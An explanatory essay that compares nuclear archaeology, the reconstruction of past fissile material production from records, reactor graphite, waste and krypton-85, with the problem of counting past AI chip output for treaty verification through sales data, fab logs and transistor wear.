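# How reconstructing AI chip output differs from reconstructing fissile material production

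## The two things to be counted and why outsiders want to count them

Nuclear archaeology is the reconstruction of a state's past production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Researchers use old operating records, measurements at the plants and the waste the plants left. They have worked on it since about 1990, largely to support disarmament. A state that promises to give up its weapons has to convince others that it has not kept material for new ones, and nobody can judge that without some idea of how much it made.

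A similar question now arises about AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models in data centres. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would limit or monitor the use of these chips, but a limit would have little effect if one party held a large number that the others did not know about. Inspectors would therefore have to work out how many chips exist and where they went, including chips sold years before any agreement. The nuclear case is the obvious precedent, though the evidence would be very different.

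### Fissile material

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) are called fissile materials. Every nuclear explosive, from the first fission bombs to modern thermonuclear weapons, needs one or the other, as Friess, Kütt and colleagues note in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*.

Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is made in an enrichment plant. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. The plant, now usually a hall of gas centrifuges, splits its feed into a product stream richer in uranium-235 and a depleted stream, called the tails. Repeating this step many times raises the concentration of uranium-235. Above 20 per cent, the uranium counts as highly enriched, and weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent. The tails stay in storage and matter to anyone later estimating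 how much HEU the plant made.

Plutonium barely occurs in nature, so states make it in reactors. Uranium-238 in the fuel captures a neutron, then decays twice over several days to become plutonium-239. Operators remove the fuel and reprocess it, which means dissolving it and chemically separating the plutonium. Reprocessing leaves highly radioactive waste. Nearly pure plutonium-239 is best for weapons, and operators who want it remove the fuel early, because other plutonium isotopes build up the longer it stays in.

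The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, tracks nuclear material more than bombs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives two reasons. Getting the material is the hardest step in making a weapon, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and emit radiation, so they are unusually easy to track.

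Past production matters because the material lasts. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and uranium-235 one of about 700 million, so a kilogram produced in 1960 is still usable today. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) bases its yearly estimates of nuclear arsenals partly on how much fissile material it believes each state has produced. Outsiders depend more on such estimates now that the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which provided official data on deployed weapons, has expired, in February 2026. The need would be greater in a disarmament process, because inspectors would have to verify each side's starting figure to judge whether it could rebuild its arsenal while its official warhead count fell.

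Few states have offered such a figure. According to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, only the United States and the United Kingdom have published their military stocks along with some production history. The first British statement, in 1998, was essentially one sentence listing 21.9 tonnes of HEU, 7.6 tonnes of plutonium and 15,000 tonnes of other uranium.

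### AI chips

Making an AI chip involves more organizations. It begins with a designer such as Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon or Huawei. The designer generally owns no chip factory and sends its design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest, and SMIC is the main one in China. The foundry prints many copies of the processor on a silicon wafer, which a machine then cuts into separate pieces called dies.

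A processor die becomes an AI chip only when it is packaged with other parts. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* describes a typical package as a compute die with stacks of memory beside it and a slab of silicon wiring underneath that joins them. The stacks are high-bandwidth memory, which a few firms make, chiefly SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. In the current standard, one stack holds up to 16 memory dies. The stacks sit less than a tenth of a millimetre from the processor because a circuit board cannot carry the 2,048 data lines that each one needs. Either the foundry or a specialist firm assembles the package, which is a separate trade called advanced packaging.

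A server maker then mounts the packages on boards, several to a server, with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. A few very large firms buy most of the finished servers. Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

Governments already have a reason to track these chips. The United States restricts their export to China, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the restrictions rely on an ability to detect diversion, the movement of chips away from their declared buyer, but do not provide it. Ansari also surveys treaty proposals that go further, including a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and a scheme for pausing AI development worldwide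 that relies on chip registries. These proposals are all still conceptual or in early negotiation.

### The balance

The same sum describes both stocks:

**stock = production + imports − exports − losses and retirements**

Imports and exports cancel for the world as a whole, but for a single state they may be the larger part of the problem or hardly matter. Nuclear-armed states made most of their weapon material at home, so reconstruction concentrates on what their plants produced. Most AI chips, however, cross at least one border between the foundry and the data centre. A state with no foundry can hold a great many chips, in which case its production term is zero and the estimate depends entirely on imports.

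The subtractions are also hard to estimate. For fissile material, they include nuclear tests, fuel burnt in reactors and material lost to waste. In 1996 the United States estimated that 3.4 tons of its plutonium had ended up as waste. Later assessments raised the figure to 12.7 tons, more than a tenth of all the plutonium the country had produced. For chips, the subtractions are breakdowns and scrapping. Epoch AI reasonably does not deduct these, because sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total.

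A declaration is a state's or company's own report of its side of this sum. Under the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons must give the IAEA an initial declaration of its nuclear material, which inspectors then check for correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by going to the listed places and measuring. Completeness is much harder to test because the declaration doesn't tell them where to look for material it omits. Production history helps here, because if the records imply more material than the state has declared, some of it may be hidden.

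South Africa shows how this works and how long it can take, even for a small programme. After the country joined the NPT, the IAEA spent 1992 and 1993 going through thousands of pages of records to calculate how much HEU South Africa should have. The calculation tracked only uranium-235. Any that entered the enrichment plant and did not leave in the tails or other waste must have left in the product. But South Africa had limited knowledge of what the tails contained, and by its own calculations this left 526 kg of uranium-235 in the product uncertain. The gap between the expected and measured stock was, by South Africa's account, less than a fifth of that. The IAEA concluded that the declaration was consistent with the records, though it could not strictly exclude additional production. Inspectors stated that the HEU was fully accounted for only after they had remeasured the waste over several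 years.

An inventory difference is the gap between the amount of material in a state's records and the amount physically found. Even a state that counts its own material honestly will have one. As of 2009 the United States held 2.4 tons less plutonium than its records implied, in theory enough for hundreds of weapons, and its difference for HEU is about 3 tons. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* adds that it is unclear whether any of the missing plutonium ever existed. Early reactor calculations and measurements were poor, and 68 per cent of the plutonium difference dates from before the late 1960s. So an inventory difference does not prove that material was stolen or concealed, but one this large could include a lot of stolen or concealed material.

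### The size of the two stocks

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, publishes the standard outside estimate. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives a world total of about 1,810 tonnes at the beginning of 2025, made up of 1,240 tonnes of HEU that has not been in a reactor and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of the HEU, about 1,100 tonnes, is in weapons or available for them, according to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*. Only about 140 tonnes of the plutonium is in weapons or available for them, because most of the rest came from civilian programmes or is under a promise not to use it in weapons.

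Part of the total is based on states' own reports. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) puts declared civilian plutonium at about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, about 5 tonnes more than a year earlier. International safeguards cover only 146 tonnes of it.

Chips need a common unit before anyone can add them up, because one model may do many times the work of another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

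**H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)**

Google's own AI chip, the seventh-generation TPU, performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion can also shrink a count. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that Nvidia sold about 274,000 of its H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, in the third quarter of 2024. Those chips count as only 41,000 H100-equivalents. The unit measures performance on paper, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real performance also depends on memory and networking. H100-equivalents are useful for estimating how much computing a country could do, but the plain number of chips is better for checking whether a particular crate has gone missing.

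By the end of 2025 chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if a chip takes one quarter to install, or 12 million if it takes two. The gap of 4 to 8 million follows entirely from the assumed delay, since nobody has counted the uninstalled chips. The sales total is also an estimate, and most of Epoch AI's ranges for its figures span a factor of about two. The total covers only five designers, with data that start in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others.

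The total has grown since. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a November 2026 page of findings, reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that shipments of Google's TPUs alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The world stock tripled in 2025, so around 13 million of the 20 million arrived that year. If 2026 added 2.5 times as many as 2025, the total is now around 50 million, though this estimate only extrapolates the trend. Declared civilian plutonium, by comparison, grew by little more than one per cent in 2024.

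### Earlier comparisons

Baker made the most detailed case that nuclear experience should encourage people who want to verify AI agreements. He reviewed three families of treaties, covering non-proliferation, American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests, and found that the strongest verification system in each family has had no known major failure. He also argued that preparation could reduce each of the main obstacles to verifying rules on AI training, such as secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent, to a level that states had coped with in the nuclear case. His optimism depends on someone developing secure and affordable ways to inspect AI hardware without exposing what it is computing, and on states setting up a first, incomplete system that they can expand quickly.

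Baker's history also describes how the IAEA's older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. Better methods of inspecting hardware would not have helped there, and they would not help with a warehouse of chips that inspectors don't know about.

Other writers have directly compared chips with fissile material. Ansari cites Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024), among others, for the view that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable because large training runs need conspicuous buildings and a great deal of electricity, states can deny others access to chips, and operations can be counted. All three properties help a regulator, but detectability is less useful for a historical count because it applies only to chips in use, and chips in storage draw no power.

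Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and collected the objections to doing so. Critics say that AI is a general-purpose technology while nuclear weapons are a narrow military one, that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop it, that people disagree about its dangers, and that it changes too fast. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That seems right, and some of the objections are much weaker for chips anyway. Chips are physical objects, unlike the software that runs on them, and the role of private companies may even help outsiders count them, because companies keep invoices of their trade with one another.

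Ansari is more cautious about the engineering. He rated 20 proposed mechanisms for governing AI through its hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters built into the chip, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years and that the new chips would need another 4 years to spread widely enough. He would accept hardware that shows signs of tampering, a standard he likens to the IAEA's, rather than require hardware that nobody can tamper with. The tens of millions of H100-equivalents already sold contain no built-in meter, so any agreement would have to establish their number from whatever evidence exists now.

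That evidence differs from the nuclear kind in who holds the records, what physical trace production leaves, and how the product is measured. A weapons programme writes and keeps most of its own records, whereas a chip designer's suppliers, customers and shareholders all hold some of the figures, enough for outsiders to estimate output from revenue. Neutrons leave a lasting mark inside a reactor, from which physicists can estimate its neutron fluence (the total number of neutrons that have passed through a unit area of material) and therefore how much plutonium it made. Chip production leaves no such mark. Plutonium is a bulk material, and every weighing has some error. Chips are separate objects that outsiders could in principle count exactly, but they would have to find several million of them.

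## What a secret reactor programme leaves behind

### The paper record

A government that makes plutonium for weapons also keeps the records of how much it made. Its reactor operators log what fuel goes in, how long it stays and at what power the reactor runs, and the government decides who may read the logs. In *Nuclear Archaeology*, one of the field's founding papers, Fetter (1993) still expects inspectors to begin with these logs. They would check them against one another and the state's declaration, and then against records of uranium mining, fuel fabrication, electricity use and reprocessing.

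Fetter objects that a state can falsify any record. People who knew the plants well could invent a consistent operating history. A state that had secretly separated some plutonium could claim that its reactor was still on its first load of fuel, and hide the spent fuel and the reprocessing. A state that had enriched uranium for weapons could claim to have made low-enriched reactor fuel instead, in an amount that would have required the same natural uranium and enrichment effort. Laboratories could probably confirm that a paper record is as old as it looks, because the composition of paper fibres and ink changes over the years, but an old record may have been false when the operator wrote it. Computer files are less reliable than paper because an operator could alter them without leaving a trace.

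Honest records can also be wrong, as they were at Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for warheads. Between 1954 and 1970 its staff recorded about 332 kg of plutonium in solid waste sent to Idaho for burial. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012) raises that to 1,101 kg. The figure for 1960 rose from 4.4 kg to 70.3 kg, while those for 1967 and 1968 fell. The department blames the instruments of the time, which were poor at measuring plutonium inside a waste container. The correction would explain most of the plant's 0.9-tonne inventory difference, so much of the "missing" plutonium was probably in the waste.

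The rise from 3.4 to 12.7 tonnes in American plutonium lost to waste, mentioned earlier, makes the bookkeeping look worse than it was. The 3.4 tonnes come from *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the Energy Department's 1996 plutonium history. The 12.7 tonnes are a preliminary outside estimate from the Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, and include 3.7 tonnes that the government knew about but had not classed as waste. By the department's own count, plutonium in waste rose from 3.9 tonnes in 1994 to 9.7 tonnes in 2009. Of that increase, 4.4 tonnes were material the department discarded between those years, mostly residues from which it had once planned to recover the plutonium. The remaining 1.4 tonnes or so are mainly corrections to old estimates. This remainder is little more than one per cent of all the plutonium the country ever acquired,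 but enough for several hundred moderately sophisticated warheads at 3 to 4 kg each.

British records err in the other direction. *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, a Ministry of Defence history from 2000, adds the plutonium that left the Aldermaston weapons site to the plutonium still in the defence stockpile and gets 17.12 tonnes. Recorded deliveries to the site total 16.83 tonnes, so Britain had 0.29 tonnes more than its records could explain. The ministry thought this reasonable given how few early records it had. Its *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium* (2006) relied on similarly incomplete records. According to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, a considerable number of the early uranium records no longer exist, and some of those that do give figures without a unit of mass. The ministry also controls access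 to the remaining records, and its *Review of nuclear archive records* announced that it had withdrawn a number of historic weapons files from the National Archives while it assessed them.

Outsiders have had no official total for Russia's production of weapon plutonium to correct. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) reports that some Russian sites had lost or destroyed records. It also describes two unofficial estimates of the country's production that the Russian researcher Anatoli Diakov published a few weeks apart in 1995, first 125 tonnes and then 150, before he settled on the lower number. The 25-tonne difference is more weapon-grade plutonium than Britain, France and Israel held between them. Wood and colleagues believed that Russia's only comprehensive account was the financial record of transfers from the atomic energy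 ministry to the defence ministry.

Secrecy is harder to keep when a programme trades with other countries, because its trading partners hold third-party records, which are invoices, accounts or shipping records kept by someone other than the inspected party. The wartime American programme bought much of its uranium from the Belgian Congo and Canada. The United States later received 5.8 tonnes of plutonium from foreign countries, about 5 per cent of all it acquired, and exported about 0.7 tonnes, including 114 kg to Japan. North Korea's research reactor ran on Soviet fuel. Christensen, Huber and Jaffke (2013), in *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*, cite an estimate that the limited fuel supply, together with inspections, kept the reactor's possible plutonium output below 1 kg, though other analysts allow for as much as 4 kg.

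Such records usually set only an upper limit on production. A seller knows how much uranium a state bought, but not how long the uranium spent in a reactor. States can also classify the trade itself, as the United States has done for plutonium it sent abroad under military agreements.

### The record in the reactor core

Reactors leave physical evidence of their output because some of their neutrons escape from the fuel. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases about 2.4 neutrons on average. In a production reactor running steadily, one of these splits another nucleus, about 0.4 are lost without causing fission, and about one enters a nucleus of uranium-238, which goes on to become plutonium-239. Each fission therefore leads to about one atom of plutonium. A megawatt-day of heat takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions, and that many plutonium atoms weigh about a gram, which gives a simple rule:

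**grams of plutonium ≈ thermal power in megawatts × days at that power**

North Korea's graphite reactor at Yongbyon has a thermal power of about 20 megawatts and holds about 50 tonnes of uranium. Christensen and colleagues calculate that each tonne of fuel had produced about 178 megawatt-days of heat by the time the reactor shut down for 70 days in 1989. That is 178 × 50 = 8,900 megawatt-days for the whole core, equivalent to 445 days at full power. The rule of one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day gives 8.9 kg, and their detailed simulation gives 8.83 kg. The rule overestimates the plutonium in fuel that stays in the reactor longer, because some of the plutonium splits or turns into heavier isotopes. A later core reached 648 megawatt-days per tonne, for which the rule gives 32.4 kg and the simulation 27.7 kg.

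An inspector who distrusts the operating log has no reliable number of days to put into this formula, but can instead find out how many neutrons struck the permanent parts of the core. In the most common type of production reactor, the main permanent part is a large stack of graphite with a thousand or more channels for fuel. The graphite is a moderator, which means it slows neutrons so that they are more likely to cause fission. Operators replace the fuel often, but the graphite stays for the life of the reactor.

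Even very pure graphite contains traces of calcium, nickel, titanium and other elements. When an atom of one of these captures a neutron, it becomes a heavier isotope or a different element. As long as only a small share of the atoms has changed,

**new atoms ≈ original atoms × σ × Φ**

where Φ is the neutron fluence and σ, the cross-section, measures how readily the original isotope captures a neutron. For calcium-40, σ is 0.41 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. Fetter expected a production reactor that ran half the time for 40 years to reach a fluence of 10²² to 10²³ neutrons per square centimetre. At the lower figure, about 0.4 per cent of the calcium-40 turns into calcium-41. Calcium is itself only a trace in the graphite, but a mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates atoms by mass, can measure concentrations below one part per billion.

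Fetter set five conditions for choosing which nuclide (an isotope of a given element) to measure. It must have a half-life of at least 100 years, so that little of it decays before anyone takes a sample. It must be almost absent from nature, so that whatever inspectors find came from the reactor. It cannot be a noble gas, because those tend to escape. It cannot be a fission product, a heavy element such as plutonium, or a decay product of such an element, because leaking fuel could contaminate the sample with these. Slow neutrons must also be able to produce it from a naturally occurring isotope.

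Fetter counted 67 nuclides that live long enough and do not occur in nature. Two are noble gases, 23 fall in the range of fission products, and another 23 are heavy elements or their decay products. Slow neutrons can produce ten of the remaining 19.

| Nuclide | Approximate half-life in years | Elements that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Beryllium-10 | 1.6 million | Beryllium |
| Carbon-14 | 5,700 | Carbon, nitrogen, oxygen |
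| Chlorine-36 | 301,000 | Chlorine, potassium |
| Calcium-41 | 103,000 | Calcium |
| Nickel-59 | 75,000 | Nickel |
| Nickel-63 | 100 | Nickel, zinc |
| Rhenium-186m | 200,000 | Rhenium |
| Iridium-192m2 | 241 | Iridium |
| Lead-205 | 19 million | Lead |
| Bismuth-210m | 3 million | Bismuth |

Fetter preferred calcium-41 and nickel-59 for graphite, and nickel-59 and nickel-63 for steel. Carbon-14 is less suitable for graphite, even though graphite is almost pure carbon, because nitrogen also produces it. Eight parts per million of nitrogen produce as much carbon-14 as all the carbon-13 in the graphite does, and the amount of nitrogen changes during the reactor's life.

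He thought inspectors could estimate plutonium production to within about 10 per cent by taking samples from several dozen points in the core. The laboratory work would contribute only a few per cent of error. Most of the rest would come from uncertainty about the reactor's design and operation, so honest records would improve even this method.

### Tests on real reactors

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States developed the idea into the graphite isotope ratio method. It compares two isotopes of one element, such as boron-10 and boron-11, rather than measuring the amount of a single nuclide. Gesh (2004) explains in *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* that analysts therefore don't need to know how much boron the new graphite contained. The ratio starts at its natural value and changes as neutrons convert the boron-10. Boron changes quickly, so it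 suits low-fluence reactors, while titanium is better for reactors that have run for decades.

To take a sample, engineers put a cutting machine into a fuel channel and remove a plug of graphite about 1 cm across and 2 cm long. They measure its isotope ratio, and a computer model of the channel converts the ratio into grams of plutonium per centimetre of fuel at that spot. At BEPO, a British experimental reactor, measurements at one location implied about 0.16 grams per centimetre. To estimate the total, analysts fit a smooth three-dimensional map to the results from all the samples and add up the plutonium over the whole core.

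The main full-scale test took place from 1995 to 1997 at Trawsfynydd, a commercial power reactor in Wales. The operator, Nuclear Electric, supplied the design and the fuel history but withheld its plutonium figure, so the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* was blind. From 90 samples, the team estimated 3.63 tonnes, with a standard error of 5.2 per cent. According to Wood and colleagues, this was within 0.3 per cent of the operator's figure. Agreement that close must be partly luck, since the team's calculated error was about 17 times larger. The test also covered only one reactor, and its operator cooperated. Five per cent seems a fairer guide to the method's accuracy.

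Wood and colleagues calculated that about 30 well-placed samples would give an error of 7 per cent if inspectors knew very little about how a reactor had run. They expected 2 to 3 per cent if inspectors had realistic knowledge of details such as temperatures and fuel. The error in a national total could be smaller still, because errors at different reactors partly cancel. If inspectors measured each of Russia's 13 production reactors to 5 per cent, and the errors were independent, the error in the total would be about 1.4 per cent, or about 2 tonnes. Diakov's two estimates differ by 25 tonnes. The errors would not be fully independent, since many of the reactors share a design. But there is little point in aiming for an error much below 1 or 2 per cent, because nobody knows more precisely than that how much plutonium the reprocessing plants lost.

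Russia and the United States never got that far. Scientists from seven Russian institutes discussed the method with the American team in Moscow in 2001 and showed some enthusiasm, but Wood and colleagues still thought it premature to propose using it on the production reactors. The United States held joint sampling exercises with Canada in 2021 and Britain in 2022. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* found no published national declaration that mentions using such methods.

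### Strengths and gaps of the physical record

The main advantage of irradiated graphite over a logbook is that its record is cumulative. Each new load of fuel adds neutrons to the same total, so a state cannot erase an early production run by removing the fuel. The total is also roughly proportional to the plutonium produced, which lets inspectors calculate how much was made as well as show that production took place. The record also lasts, because the method relies on isotopes that are stable or decay very slowly. Inspectors can therefore measure them at any time after irradiation, as Gesh (2005) noted in a later talk.

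The graphite is also hard to tamper with. It forms a large radioactive structure in a known building, so a state would struggle to replace it unnoticed. Running the reactor always changes the graphite's isotope ratios, whether or not anyone keeps records. Gesh considers the method resistant to tampering because only neutron irradiation can change those ratios in the way the method measures.

An operator can also use a reactor's spare neutrons to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the yield of warheads, by putting in lithium-6 instead of uranium-238. The fluence in the structure is much the same either way, so a state could pass off some of its plutonium production as tritium. Fetter concluded that inspectors could only check whether the two declared amounts together fit the fluence. The problem arises mainly in reactors moderated by heavy water (water made with a heavier form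 of hydrogen). The United States used such reactors to make both products.

Heavy-water reactors are harder to sample than graphite ones because their moderator is a liquid. Inspectors must instead sample a metal part that has stayed in the core throughout the reactor's operation, and there may not be enough of it. This matters more for the United States, where five of the 14 production reactors used heavy water, than for Russia, where all 13 used graphite.

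Dismantling does more damage because it can destroy the information about where each graphite block stood, even if the state keeps every block. Analysts need those positions to fit their map. Maintenance and leaks cause smaller problems. Russian operators replaced the graphite sleeves that lined the fuel channels, so a sleeve has received only part of the reactor's lifetime fluence. Several reactors also had water leaks, which could have carried fresh impurities with natural isotope ratios into the graphite. Wood and colleagues thought inspectors could overcome both problems by cutting deeper samples and avoiding the damaged areas.

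Even perfect samples would give total plutonium production only for the reactors that inspectors have found. They would not show where the plutonium went after it left the core.

Enrichment plants have no equivalent of the graphite stack, so Fetter's method for them relies on the tails. The quantity of tails alone does not show what the plant produced, because a tonne containing 0.2 per cent uranium-235 could be left over from making 5.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium or 220 kg of reactor fuel. But natural uranium also contains a trace of uranium-234, which is lighter than uranium-235 and separates from uranium-238 more readily. The longer chain of stages needed for weapon-grade uranium removes more uranium-234, so the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails is 10 to 12 per cent higher than after making reactor fuel.

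This evidence is less dependable than irradiated graphite. The share of uranium-234 in natural ore can vary by more than 10 per cent, so inspectors need to know what ore the plant used. A state could also move and hide the incriminating containers of tails, or use up their contents. The United States, for example, has put depleted uranium into ballast and bullets. A small programme would have far less to hide than a large one, for which hiding the tails would be a major undertaking. Fetter calculated that concealing a tenth of American HEU production would mean hiding 100,000 tons of depleted uranium.

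### North Korea's waste samples

The best-known use of physical evidence against a declaration involved waste rather than graphite. After its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1992, North Korea declared that it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, and had recovered 84 grams of plutonium (some accounts say about 90) from damaged rods. Inspectors found that 2.4 per cent of this plutonium was plutonium-240. They also sampled the liquid waste from reprocessing, which always retains a little plutonium, and found that the share of plutonium-240 there was about 2.25 per cent.

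The share of plutonium-240 depends on how long the operator irradiated the fuel, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should have matching shares. North Korea's differed slightly, so other fuel must have gone through the reprocessing plant. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms of undeclared plutonium from the fuel of the graphite reactor, the research reactor or both. Other samples pointed to at least three reprocessing campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

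The samples disproved the declaration but didn't establish how much plutonium had been separated. Estimates still ranged from the declared 90 grams or so up to 14 kg, enough for two or more bombs. The inspectors had measured only a few isotopes, too few to identify several batches mixed in one tank. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche, 2024) tests a statistical method that uses many more isotopes, though only on simulated data.

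The fuel still in the reactor offered another way to settle the matter. If the operators had replaced only a few hundred damaged rods in 1989, as they claimed, the replacements would show less irradiation than their neighbours. If they had replaced the whole core, irradiation would vary smoothly across it. To check, inspectors needed to measure about 300 of the roughly 8,000 rods and know where each had been. But in 1994 North Korea unloaded the core very quickly and appears to have deliberately mixed up the rods. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, said the agency's ability to resolve the question had been "seriously eroded".

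Mixing up the rods did not affect the graphite. Christensen and colleagues compared two possible histories that leave the fuel equally irradiated, one with a complete change of core in 1989 and one without. By their figures, the change of core would have added 178 megawatt-days per tonne to the 648 that the later fuel received. The graphite would then have absorbed roughly 27 per cent more neutrons, a difference several times the error of the Trawsfynydd test. They noted in 2013 that the graphite was still available. But the reactor has irradiated more fuel since 1994, and inspectors would have to subtract that contribution before they could tell whether the core was replaced in 1989.

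### What outsiders can measure without access

All these methods need the state's permission to take samples. Without it, outsiders can watch a reactor by satellite for signs that it is running, such as steam from its cooling system, and multiply the days it ran by an assumed power. This gives a rough figure at best. Operators repeatedly raised the power of American and Russian production reactors, often to several times the original design, so an estimate that assumes the original power will be far too low.

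Christensen and colleagues propose detecting antineutrinos, particles that fission produces in enormous numbers and that no practical shield can stop. A five-tonne detector about 20 metres from a reactor could track its power and the plutonium in its fuel. The detector would have to be on the site, but nobody would need to enter the building. They also consider a detector at North Korea's research reactor, where inspectors already had access, to pick up antineutrinos from the graphite reactor nearby. In principle, this could have measured the plutonium in the suspected first core to within about 2.6 kg. That figure leaves out background radiation, which they estimate would have produced more than a thousand false signals for each real one.

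Krypton-85, a radioactive noble gas with a half-life of about 11 years, can be measured from much farther away. About 0.3 per cent of uranium-235 fissions produce it. Fetter ruled out noble gases as a record inside the core because they escape, but outsiders can measure krypton-85 because it escapes. Most of it stays sealed in the fuel until a reprocessing plant cuts the fuel open and dissolves it. The gas reacts with almost nothing, so plants have generally released it through their chimneys. Lightly irradiated fuel contains roughly one gram of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium, so the amount released indicates how much plutonium the plant has separated.

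During the Cold War, American analysts used krypton-85 to estimate Soviet plutonium production. They measured the amount in the atmosphere, allowed for decay, subtracted what American and other known plants had released, and attributed the remainder to the Soviet Union. Any error in the other countries' figures therefore carried over into the Soviet estimate. The remainder also included krypton from civilian reprocessing, and power-reactor fuel releases more krypton per kilogram of plutonium because it stays in the reactor longer.

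Detecting a small programme from its krypton-85 has become harder because large civilian plants, above all La Hague in France, have released far more of the gas than such a programme would. Samplers close downwind can still detect an individual plant, but using a passing plume to estimate how much plutonium was separated requires good weather data and some luck. A state could also trap the gas, or store its spent fuel and reprocess it later. After 40 years, less than a tenth of the krypton-85 remains, mixed with releases from every other plant, so a historical estimate depends on air samples collected at the time.

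## What a chip carries in place of a neutron record

A reactor's graphite holds a record of how much plutonium the reactor made, and it stays behind when the plutonium leaves. A chip factory, or fab, contains nothing similar. Because the chips leave the fab, any physical evidence of past output must come from the machines left behind or from chips that inspectors have found.

### Evidence in the fab

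Fetter did not expect a nuclear plant's design to reveal how much material the plant had made, because the same plant could have had many operating histories. The same is true of a fab. Its size and machines set an upper limit on output, but it may have run well below capacity for years. To estimate actual output, inspectors would need to find something that production itself had changed.

Fab tools change with use, but those changes are a poor record of how much the tools have produced. An etching machine, which carves circuit patterns with reactive gas, slowly erodes the parts around the wafer. A deposition machine coats its own walls as it coats wafers. Operators routinely replace the eroded parts and clean the chambers, because stray particles ruin chips, so a tool's wear mostly reflects the time since its last service. A production line also makes many products. The same machines may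 process AI chips one week and phone processors the next, and both cause much the same wear. Even a perfect count of the wafers that had passed through a machine would not give the number of AI chips. Reactors that made both tritium and plutonium posed a milder version of this problem, since they had only two main products.

Fabs test the dies on each wafer, sort them into bins by quality, and log each die's bin in a standard file format. According to *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022), investigators could search these logs for missing dies if they suspected an employee of smuggling defective chips out of the foundry. The files also include an audit trail of every modification. This is a good defence against a dishonest employee, but a weaker one against a dishonest company or a state that controls it, because whoever runs the test system could produce false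 files from the start. Fetter raised the same objection to reactor logs.

### Wear in the transistors

Neutrons damage a reactor's materials as well as changing their isotopes. Fetter notes that this damage also tracks the neutron fluence, though less accurately. Engineers can measure a kind of damage in chips too.

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage applied to it passes a threshold. Use wears it in two ways, both of which slow the circuit down. Holding it on gradually raises the threshold, an effect called bias temperature instability. Switching it causes hot carrier injection, in which energetic charges lodge in its insulating layer.

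Most research on measuring this wear aims to catch recycled chips, which dealers remove from old circuit boards and sell as new. *Silicon Dating* (Williams, Lind and colleagues, 2020) cites a figure that these make up 80 to 90 per cent of counterfeit chips in circulation. One approach is to time signals as they cross the chip. *Quantifiable Assurance* (2022) explains that the longer the delay, the more likely the chip has already been used. Another approach uses a ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverters, which keeps the signal flipping between 0 and 1. The loop's frequency falls as its transistors age (*Extending Silicon Lifetime*, 2025). New chips also differ slightly in speed, so a tester needs something to compare the frequency with. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) describes a design with two oscillators, one always on and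 one rarely used, in which a gap between their frequencies reveals past use.

Such a sensor has to be designed into the chip, and Williams and colleagues point out that the vast majority of chips have none. They used ordinary on-chip memory instead. Each memory cell contains two inverters that compete when the power comes on, and the cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on which side has the lower threshold. In a new chip, about half the cells start up as 1. But software stores more zeros than ones, and a cell that holds a 0 for a long time becomes more likely to start up as a 1, so the share of cells that start up as 1 rises as the chip is used.

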